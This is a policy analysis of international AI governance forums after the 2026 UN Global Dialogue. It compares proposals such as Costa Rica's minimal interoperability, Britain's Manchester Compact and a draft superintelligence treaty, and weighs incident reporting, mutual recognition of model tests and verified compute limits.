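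Governments can also leave a meeting with different accounts of it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue had called for a global governance system. António Guterres made such a call in his opening speech, but the Dialogue could not, because it does not negotiate texts. Someone who read only the Chinese report would expect more agreement than the co-chairs found.

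### Whether the Dialogue is too weak to be useful

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the wide participation but argue that the Dialogue has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They also complain that it largely avoided warfare, domestic surveillance and the responsibility of particular companies and governments for harm. In their view, researchers and civil society groups have already documented many of these harms, but action is lacking.

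A forum's lack of legal authority matters less for shared understanding than for enforcement. A forum can write a glossary or compare three licensing schemes without legal power. Legislatures copied the OECD's definition of an AI system even though the OECD could not impose it. The lack of negotiations may even help. Camelli and de Mooij suggest that delegates can speak more candidly about trade-offs when they are not negotiating a text.

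The co-chairs had to leave out warfare because the General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to non-military matters. They could have included domestic surveillance, which falls within the mandate. Governments can hardly agree on what "human oversight" requires without discussing how police forces use AI.

Lack of money is a bigger obstacle than lack of authority. The UN gave the Dialogue no new funds from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and on staff from existing bodies. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, coordinate its secretariat. A careful comparison of national rules would need lawyers and engineers who can read the rules in many languages, and nobody has paid for such a team.

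The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The UN describes it as a yearly event, but participants in the Brookings discussion said its current mandate covers only one more session. A new Secretary-General takes over in January 2027. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the new leader could give the Dialogue less attention but could not abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it.

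### Costa Rica's minimum

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology, made the most practical proposal in Geneva. She called it "minimal viable interoperability", meaning the few things countries' rules need in common before officials can use each other's evidence. She listed five of these and wanted progress on them before the 2027 session. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later.

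She began with how concentrated AI development is. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Bogantes Zamora said the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks people measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they test. Small countries that do not help write the common terms will have to judge AI systems by terms that others wrote.

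Work already exists on most of the five components, though some are much closer to completion than others:

| Component | What governments could start from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | The OECD's definition of an AI system; the American and Chinese glossaries | Terms such as "loss of control" still cover different events |
| Comparable risk classes | Compute thresholds in the EU, South Korea and American states | China's filing rules look at influence on the public instead |
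| Consistent documentation | The Hiroshima questionnaire | Companies answer in their own words |
| Compatible incident reports | The OECD's 29 criteria | Laws disagree about which events to report |
| Testing in many languages | The UN Panel's findings on weak safeguards | Few test questions exist in languages with little digital text |

Chatham House supports the proposal and describes the five components as technical and not overtly political. That description is fair for documentation but less so for risk classes, because China puts political content among the gravest risks and the EU does not, a disagreement that a committee of engineers cannot settle.

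The May 2027 deadline looks too early for the whole package. Experts at Brookings and Tsinghua began their dialogue in 2019 and published their first glossaries five years later. A common form for incident reports is more realistic by then, because the OECD has already drafted one and governments could use it without changing their laws.

The speaker in Geneva did not say who would do the work. Two months later, in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) asked the UN to compile a common reference baseline from existing texts. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society. The texts they list include the OECD's principles, the Hiroshima code, the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and standards from ISO and NIST. China belongs to UNESCO and ISO, and one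 Chinese company signed the Seoul pledges, but the other texts come from bodies that do not include China. Chinese officials might reasonably want some of their own standards added before they accept the list as a common baseline.

The two also proposed that a few countries link their regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators already do this through the Global Financial Innovation Network. If Kenyan and Brazilian officials supervised the same trial of an AI system for hospitals, each would see what the other's rules require in practice. They would learn more from this than from exchanging copies of their laws, though a hospital trial would teach them little about frontier models.

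### Common understandings by 2027

The second session is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have to seek "common understandings", which will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

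Williams and Cha have 200 days, while their predecessors had 249 between their appointment and the end of the Geneva session. Their task is also harder, because their predecessors only had to hold a discussion and summarise it.

How hard it is depends on how they read the phrase. They could meet the deadline with a list of topics on which nobody objects to further work, such as child safety, capacity and incident reporting. Governments would learn little from it. The co-chairs could instead describe each topic in enough detail to show where countries stand, as in this invented pair of texts:

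| Reading | What the text might say about incident reporting |
|---|---|
| A list of priorities | "Incident reporting is a priority for international cooperation." |
| A description of options | "Some states require reports within hours and others within 15 days. They use different definitions of an incident, and they disagree about whether to send reports to foreign governments." |

Governments could accept the second text without changing their positions, but it would still be harder to negotiate because delegates would have to check whether it described their own rules correctly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but tends to pull any agreed text towards the lowest common denominator. Describing disagreements is one way to avoid this, since each government would have to approve only the account of its own views.

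### A proposal for an options paper

The UN has no document that compares institutional options for AI governance and shows governments what each would involve. Camelli and de Mooij proposed one in January 2026, as the last of six annexes to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". The Secretary-General would map the existing bodies, identify gaps between them and present three models for coordinating their work: an AI governance council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, and a global observatory. The document would state each model's functions and who would report to whom.

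This format suits a divided membership because members could reject one model without rejecting all three. An American diplomat who opposes any global authority, for example, could see from such a paper that an observatory might only collect and publish information, while a council might acquire more influence.

However, the paper would compare ways of coordinating institutions, not the mechanisms those institutions might run, so a government could not learn from it whether licensing costs more than outside testing. Two of the other annexes come closer to comparing mechanisms. One would set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories. Another would map equivalent requirements across national rules and supply templates for mutual recognition. Governments could ask for the same side-by-side comparison of incident reporting, testing and licensing, with columns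 for cost, staff, secrets exposed and strength of evidence.

The US government might see a paper from the Secretary-General's office as advocacy, because Guterres has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. Outside experts could write the draft instead, and governments could attach comments but not delete anything.

There is little sign that the UN has taken up the idea. Governments would have endorsed all six annexes in the first six months of the proposed 24-month timetable, but the co-chairs' four areas of convergence mention neither a roadmap nor an options paper. Camelli and de Mooij also already favour the UN, arguing in the opening chapter of their brief that it must lead. Their proposed comparison does not depend on that view, and another forum could carry it out.

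### The AI summits, the G7 and the OECD

The AI summits have helped produce one shared reference, the International AI Safety Report. They are less suited to slow work on definitions, because each host sets a new agenda and supplies new staff. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the changing names reflect how far the agenda has moved.

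A working group for the Paris summit discussed how to make standards and policies interoperable. Its co-chairs described the exchanges as important "albeit inconclusive", according to Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. A year later in India, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. American officials may still attend future summits, but they probably won't endorse a common rulebook.

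The OECD is better placed to write definitions and keep them current. It has permanent staff, a committee that can revise a text, and a form for incident reports. The G7 provides political backing, though not reliably. In May 2026 officials updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima code, partly to encourage use of the OECD's incident categories. But G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process.

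China's absence limits what either body can do alone. An OECD glossary of frontier AI terms would help lawyers in Tokyo and Ottawa, but a Chinese regulator could ignore it. France widened the discussion at Évian by inviting India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea, but this did not bring in China. The OECD could still draft terms for a wider forum to amend, as long as it did not present them as finished.

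### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek an agreement on AI. The G20 has an advantage over the G7 because it includes both the United States and China, and over the UN because it is much smaller. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was already presenting Britain as an "honest broker" in September 2026.

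The plan now has a name and an outline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
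- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third point to mechanisms, incident reporting and outside checks. The first and fourth are results governments would like, with no method given for achieving them. The first may also be out of reach for now. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

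All four leave the difficult terms undefined. "Quickly" could mean within four hours, as in China's cybersecurity rules, or within 15 days, as in California's law. "Independent" could mean free of the developer's control, as in the European Code, or run by a government agency. Signing the compact as it stands could therefore give G20 leaders only about as much shared understanding as the Bletchley Declaration did.

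The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and this document may be more useful than the one that follows. If it sets out several versions of each standard and what each version would require, G20 officials would have a comparison of options to work from. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those without evaluators of their own.

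Chatham House considers Britain well placed for this role because it has a strong research base and talks to both Washington and Beijing. Britain's domestic law is a weakness, because it does not require the independent checks that Britain will be asking other governments to accept. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting leaves Britain free to adapt its law to whatever the G20 agrees, but other governments may ask why they should go first.

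The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The United States might accept a voluntary compact that creates no new body, since it already has a voluntary testing scheme and has agreed to an incident channel with China. It would probably refuse anything resembling a global regulator.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. At a conference there in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for innovation and for helping countries develop their own AI capabilities.

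Participants in the Brookings discussion were unimpressed, noting that no Western country and few African ones had signed. Some saw the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. This is an early judgement from a mostly Western group that met within days of the signing, and Brookings published the remarks without names. The participants also thought China had so far helped other countries more through free AI models than through diplomacy.

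The organisation could be useful even if the United States never joins. Its members could agree on Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese terms for AI risks and publish how these correspond to the OECD's terms. They could also develop tests in languages that American companies neglect. But if the organisation produces a rival vocabulary without showing how it corresponds to the OECD's, a country that buys AI systems from both China and the United States will have to learn two sets of terms for the same risks.

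### Official and unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

The United States and China could settle some definitions faster than any larger forum because they don't have to consult 161 other delegations. They need to agree on what an "incident" is before their new channel can work well. Their officials can also discuss matters that neither side would raise at the UN, such as military uses of AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue they scheduled for November 2026 has produced any shared definitions.

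Other countries have reasons both to welcome talks between the United States and China and to worry about them. At the Geneva session, Romania praised the "bilateral dialogue underway between leading AI powers" and hoped it would deepen. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted the UN could achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open model causes an incident. But the two governments could also choose a definition of "incident" that suits their companies. If they counted only attacks on critical infrastructure, neither would notify a small country whose health records an AI agent had copied.

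Unofficial dialogues have a longer record. They produced the American and Chinese glossaries, which remain the most detailed comparison of the two countries' AI terms. They also produced the statements by Chinese and Western scientists on red lines. Experts who do not speak for their governments can admit that a national definition is poor or try out a compromise that an official could not mention.

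That freedom leaves governments with little basis for judging how seriously to take the views expressed. The Brookings meeting, part of a series called the Forum for Cooperation on AI, followed a rule against attributing remarks to speakers. A reader can learn that "several participants" had doubts about an American initiative, but not whether they were diplomats, academics or company employees.

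The results also need a route into official talks. One route is to invite the officials:

- **New York, February 2026.** Ambassadors, UN staff, experts and industry representatives spent two hours discussing how to use the UN Panel and Dialogue, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).
- **A workshop series across several regions.** Experts discussed cooperation on standards and data, and the Dialogue's co-chairs came to report on their plans, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* describes.

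These meetings gave experts access to the people designing the Dialogue. A joint glossary would need more than access, such as a government to submit it to the co-chairs as a starting text.

### Many forums and no single head

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning that several bodies deal with the same subject and none has authority over the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of rules about plant genes. A seed company could fall under three sets of these rules. Diplomats at the UN's food agency had treated crop varieties as a common heritage, the Convention on Biological Diversity gave each state rights over its own, and the World Trade Organization required members to protect new varieties as intellectual property.

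Even more bodies deal with AI. Between mid-June and late July 2026, officials could attend the G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, two ITU events, the Shanghai conference and ministerial meetings of Asia-Pacific economies. The names can also confuse people. In July 2025 the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*), a year before the UN Dialogue met in the same city. Coordination is weak inside the UN as well. Its agencies run 623 projects to build AI skills and institutions, and only 87 involve more than one agency.

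**One reason to divide the work among several forums** is that no forum passes every test. Drafting definitions requires permanent staff, which the OECD has. Secrets have to be discussed in a small group, which rules out giving every country a say in the same forum. Chatham House argues that smaller coalitions can make progress on matters such as watermarks for AI-generated images while the full UN membership is deadlocked. One speaker at the Brookings meeting compared the UN's best role to that of an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without replacing them. Having several forums also means that if the General Assembly does not renew the Dialogue after May 2027, work at the OECD and between American and Chinese experts can continue.

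The case against using several forums is that governments can pick the one that suits them. The United States avoids the UN and prefers bilateral deals and Pax Silica. China wants the main channel to be the UN, where developing countries hold most of the votes, and is building an organisation in Shanghai. Britain chose the G20 for the year it holds the chair. A government that loses an argument in one body about how to define an incident can reopen it in another, and then cite whichever text requires the least of it.

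The OECD and the G20 have run one set of international tax negotiations, and the UN has since begun work on its own tax convention. Camelli and de Mooij cite the tension between the two efforts as a warning about duplicated work, and they expect supporters of the Hiroshima process to be similarly wary of UN coordination.

Small states suffer most when talks are spread across many forums. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot send them to six meetings in six weeks, so it misses some of the meetings where others write the terms. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in Geneva that fragmented rules also let developers move to countries with weaker oversight and push poorer states to adopt dominant frameworks that may not fit them.

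Forum shopping does less damage to a vocabulary than to a binding rule. If the OECD and the Shanghai organisation define "incident" differently, a comparison table can record the difference, and no company escapes a duty because of it. The damage occurs when legislatures later copy the rival definitions into law. This is a reason to compare terms early, but not a strong reason to insist on a single forum, because the United States would stay out of one at the UN and China would stay out of one at the G7.

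The forums' memberships also overlap more than the rivalry suggests. Costa Rica made its proposal at the UN, and El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue there, within two weeks of both countries joining Pax Silica. States like these could bring the same list of terms to each forum.

Incident reporting would be a good first subject. American and Chinese experts could apply their definitions to a dozen invented cases and note where their answers differ. OECD staff could match those cases to their reporting form. G20 officials could then compare deadlines and decide which events they all want to hear about, and the UN co-chairs could put the result to the countries that had no part in it. The two governments with an incident channel could start using the agreed cases at once. Each step has a plausible host, but nobody has the job of passing the work from one to the next. A small secretariat to do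 that would probably achieve more than another summit.

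## How proposals for international institutions are classified and compared

Any forum that compares options for governments will need a way to organize them. Researchers have proposed dozens of international institutions and agreements for AI, and several groups have sorted these proposals into types. The classifications help a government find the proposals relevant to it, but they are less useful for choosing between proposals because they include little about cost or effectiveness.

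### Three ways of sorting proposals

Ho and colleagues started with functions instead of organisations. They judged whether each of eight functions would serve each of four objectives: spreading useful technology, harmonising regulation, making AI safe, and managing rivalry between states. Of the 32 answers, 9 are "yes", 15 are "no" and 8 are "maybe". Monitoring compliance, for example, gets a "yes" for managing rivalry but only a "maybe" for safety.

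They grouped the functions into four possible institutions, each with a real-world model:

- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would assess the evidence, like the climate panel.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, like the UN's civil aviation body.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, as Gavi does with vaccines.
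- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers shared computing power and access to models, like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Ho and colleagues also name the main obstacles to each proposed institution. The Collaborative might spread dangerous technology, and the Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. They leave open whether new or existing bodies should do the work, and they do not estimate costs. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that the Governance Organization would help regulate.

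*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a report for the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models by function. Two models cover institutions that would build agreement, one among scientists and the other among governments. The other five cover institutions that would coordinate policy, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research or distribute benefits.

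The seven models overlap considerably. The four institutions that Ho and colleagues designed appear under five of the models, because one of the four, the Governance Organization, both coordinates policy and enforces it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or one of its programmes serves as an example for four models. The review covers only new institutions, so it leaves out treaties without a permanent body and most proposals to extend existing organisations. It also leaves the effectiveness of each model to later research. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague about the features an institution would need, which makes their costs hard to estimate.

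*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) came closer to comparing mechanisms. It broke down proposals for agreements published since 2023 into the threshold at which rules begin, the duties above it, the legal form, and five supporting processes such as auditing and verification. This reveals disagreements that classifying proposals by institution would hide. For example, one proposal would start regulation at 10²¹ operations and another at 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher, so two diplomats who both favour "a compute threshold" could have very different sets of models in mind.

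| Classification | What it sorts | By what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Functions, then four model institutions | The objectives each function serves | Costs; whether to use new or existing bodies |
| Maas and Villalobos | 49 proposals for new institutions | Seven functions | Effectiveness; treaties without institutions; where to host a new body |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Parts of proposed safety agreements | Threshold, duties, legal form and supporting processes | Risks to jobs, equality and the environment; a comparison of costs |

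Classifications of institutions are a poor guide to individual mechanisms, because one mechanism can belong to several institutions. A government looking up incident reporting, for example, would have trouble with all three. Ho and colleagues do not list it as a separate function. Maas and Villalobos mention an incident database under scientific consensus and early warnings under emergency response. Scholefield and colleagues recommend reporting mainly as groundwork for a treaty, since evidence of harm could win public support for one.

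Newer classifications fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides governance into seven building blocks and rates existing initiatives on each as sufficient, insufficient or nonexistent. It found no initiatives for emergency response or compliance, though the incident channel between the United States and China is now a start on emergency response. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) codes fifteen institutions and instruments, including China's new organisation, and also records what each stands for. This could help explain why a state would join one body and avoid another with similar functions.

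### What writers borrow from nuclear history

Many proposals take their shape from an existing institution, and nuclear institutions are the most popular source when the subject is catastrophe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. They borrow from four areas:

- **The first years of the atomic bomb.** In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected this Baruch Plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some writers conclude that an AI agreement will fail if it locks in one country's lead.
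- **Military strategy.** One group adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to dominate through AI because rivals could sabotage its data centres.
- **International institutions.** Writers propose inspections like the IAEA's, or treat AI chips like uranium, as an ingredient that governments can count and control.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Nuclear plants offer models for risk limits, accident reporting and insurance against very large losses.

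The analogy between AI and nuclear technology is flawed in several ways. Uranium is radioactive and bulky, while AI chips give off no radiation and anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them. Governments controlled early nuclear research, but private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster than institutions usually do, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree on its danger.

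Some of the differences make AI easier to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three make the memory that frontier chips need. Inspectors could monitor that supply chain at a few sites.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who reject it because the technologies differ. Even without a close likeness, the analogy can supply concepts, warn of approaches that failed, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. Differences can be informative too, as when a nuclear inspection method would miss a copied file. The argument is persuasive, but Hatz selected works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. Writers who found the comparison unhelpful had less reason to produce such a work, so the review is better evidence of how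 people use the analogy than of how often it leads to good policy.

### How an analogy can settle the argument too early

People who start from "an IAEA for AI" or "a CERN for AI" have chosen a function, inspection or research respectively, before asking which one governments need most. The debate then tends to be about whether AI resembles nuclear technology. Maas and Villalobos observed that many critics of enforcement proposals argued about the nuclear comparison itself. Two of them, Kaushik and Korda, likened indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. That may be a good reason to avoid a sweeping ban, but it does not help a government judge whether inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, or whether incident reports would reduce risk at lower cost.

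People who call for "an IAEA for AI" can also disagree about what the IAEA does. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors. Another writer, Stewart, thought a better model for AI would be the agency's advisory missions, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Two governments could therefore endorse the same proposal while one expects inspectors with the power to stop a release and the other expects visiting advisers.

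Comparisons with the IAEA also depend on which period of its history people have in mind. The agency was founded in 1957, but its powers to verify compliance grew in stages until the Additional Protocol of 1997. An AI agency founded in 2027 that developed at the same pace would have equivalent powers in 2067.

Analogies can make a mechanism seem to include something it lacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines national AI institutes agreeing on the steps of a good test and writing them into domestic rules, and calls this "highly similar to IAEA safeguards". But nuclear safeguards involve outside inspectors who check what a country has declared, and a shared test procedure does not. A government that accepted the comparison could mistake a common testing method for verification.

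Negotiators can avoid these problems by using the analogy to think of an option and then dropping the name. They would write down who inspects what, how often, and what happens after a bad result, and compare that description with the alternatives.

### The November 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft treaty with commentary, which is detailed enough for this kind of comparison. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, likely to cause human extinction if built with current methods. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

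The United States and China would lead an executive council, with other countries joining over time. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher than the ban's limit, so the agreement would prohibit new training on the scale that European law now regulates.

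To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move nearly all of them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The allowance is small to limit how much computing anyone could do unmonitored. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two weeks to reach 10²² operations and roughly four years to reach 10²⁴.

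A limit based only on computation would gradually stop working as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This monitoring is likely to be one of the most contested parts of the plan.

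Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. Countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and a government could abuse the surveillance powers. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist and suggest reaching an agreement in stages. In their view, even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

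The draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but leaves the details open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with a suggested four months' notice. The three classifications do not distinguish proposals by how long states would be committed.

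### Three mechanisms side by side

The table compares three mechanisms of very different strength: incident reporting between governments, mutual recognition of model tests, and the verified limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence.

"Known" means the answer follows from the mechanism's own terms or from experience. "Disputed" means governments or experts disagree, or the evidence conflicts. "Unknown" means there is no settled answer.

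| Criterion | Shared incident reporting | Mutual recognition of model tests | Verified limit on large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | **Known:** warn others and learn from accidents | **Known:** avoid repeating tests | **Known:** prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Information a state must reveal | **Disputed:** details of accidents, but which ones? | **Disputed:** test results, but how much of the evidence? | **Known:** where its AI chips are and what they are doing |
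| Means of verification | **Unknown:** how to find incidents that a state conceals | **Disputed:** repeat tests and visits to the testers | **Disputed:** chip tracking and inspections, which may miss small sites |
| Cost | **Unknown:** depends on the number of reports and investigations | **Unknown:** savings on tests, less the expense of checking foreign testers | **Disputed:** very large, but the size depends on forecasts of AI's benefits |
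| Expertise needed | **Known:** accident investigators and security specialists | **Known:** testers who can judge foreign results | **Unknown:** inspectors and chip engineers, but some of their tools do not exist yet |
| Who bears the burden | **Known:** developers, most of them American or Chinese | **Disputed:** the institutes that test, or the countries that must trust them | **Known:** developers, chip owners and AI researchers |
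| Existing evidence | **Disputed:** long use in aviation, little experience with AI | **Unknown:** a few joint tests, which may not justify recognition | **Unknown:** nuclear precedents only |

Eight of the 21 cells are known, seven are disputed and six are unknown. The known cells mostly describe a mechanism's purpose and requirements. None of the three mechanisms has a known entry for verification, cost or evidence. Governments could therefore agree on a description of all three fairly soon, but they have much less information for estimating effects.

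**Incident reporting** is already common in national rules. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on serious incidents in force across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, though sector-specific rules do not define what counts as a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. Governments also seek reports in different ways. India's guidelines propose a national database whose users would not face penalties for what they report, while South Korean guidance for financial firms requires a report even when there is only concern about a possible incident. It is unclear which approach works better for AI.

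How much a state has to reveal depends partly on the institution's design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests removing names from reports, combining them and limiting who can read them, so that companies can share lessons without exposing details of their models. But a report without names may be of little use to a government that needs to know within hours whose systems an AI agent has entered.

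The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses OECD data to show recorded AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, so some of the increase may reflect greater interest from journalists. The data also cover AI in general, not only frontier models, and do not show whether reporting incidents prevents them.

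Mutual recognition could save money for governments as well as developers. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that countries with few resources could reuse evidence about how well the safety controls around a test worked, and then check only what differs in their own case. It leaves the conditions for reusing evidence this way to future research.

Joint exercises offer a little practical experience to build on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) examined three that the international network of AI safety institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last one, and the study found no later published exercises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the network as frayed. Joint exercises are also easier than recognition, since each institute can see how its partners run the test and does not have to rely on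 the result.

A foreign test result can prove only so much, because an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. A better tester might find a capability that the first one missed. Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evaluators lack standard methods, which makes results hard to reproduce. Governments could more easily recognise a narrow finding, such as "this model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks", than a general certificate of safety.

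Scholefield and colleagues think recognition would still be necessary under a treaty, because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. American testers would then do much of the work, and a country with no frontier developer would have to trust them.

**The verified limit** is the easiest of the three to describe but the hardest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips within the system, and finding hidden chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the draft agreement, by task. Two of the proposals have no measures for finding hidden chips.

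They expect this task to fail first as training becomes more efficient. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips. By the same rough estimate, a site of that size could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in just over two days. A hundred chips in a hidden room could complete it in less than eight months, so satellites alone could not enforce the limit.

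Sales records and informants would help. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Its search covered only large sites and used public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies could probably do better.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on chip-monitoring tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules. Until those tools are ready, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips, which exposes more secrets.

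Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. Their analysis is also not fully independent of the treaty proposals, since Barten co-wrote the 2025 review, which recommends its own treaty. This connection makes their conclusion about hidden chips more credible, because that conclusion is awkward for supporters of a treaty.

### How the weights change the ranking

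A busy minister might prefer a single score to a table with 21 cells. Suppose a ministry rates the three mechanisms on four criteria from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. All the scores are invented.

| Criterion | Incident reporting | Mutual recognition | Verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk, if it works | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Protection of secrets | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Low cost | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Strength of evidence | 6 | 3 | 1 |
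| **Score with equal weights** | **6.25** | **4.75** | **3.25** |
| **Score with 70% on risk and 10% on each of the others** | **4.3** | **4.9** | **7.3** |

With equal weights, incident reporting ranks first and the verified limit last. If the ministry puts 70% of the weight on reducing risk, the order reverses. If the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, the limit ranks above reporting once reducing risk carries about 48% of the weight. Near that point, a small change in the weights would reverse the ministry's advice.

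How much weight each criterion should get depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. Finke makes this point about the conditions for relaxing a limit, and ranks four criteria for choosing them: whether a condition reflects the true level of risk, how far it preserves sovereignty, whether states can verify it, and whether it has a precedent. States that fear AI more would put less weight on the last three. Finke's example is nuclear weapons, which many states feared enough to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive.

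A factual error can also change the ranking. The limit's score of 10 for risk reduction assumes that it works. If hidden chips halved that score to 5, the limit's total under the 70% weighting would fall from 7.3 to 3.8, moving it from first place to last. A government that saw only the totals could not tell whether another country's lower score reflected different values or a different view of the evidence.

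Averages can also hide a fatal problem on one criterion behind a high score on another. For example, China might refuse foreign inspectors no matter how much the limit reduced risk. That refusal would end the negotiation, but it would appear in the ministry's table only as a 1 for secrecy.

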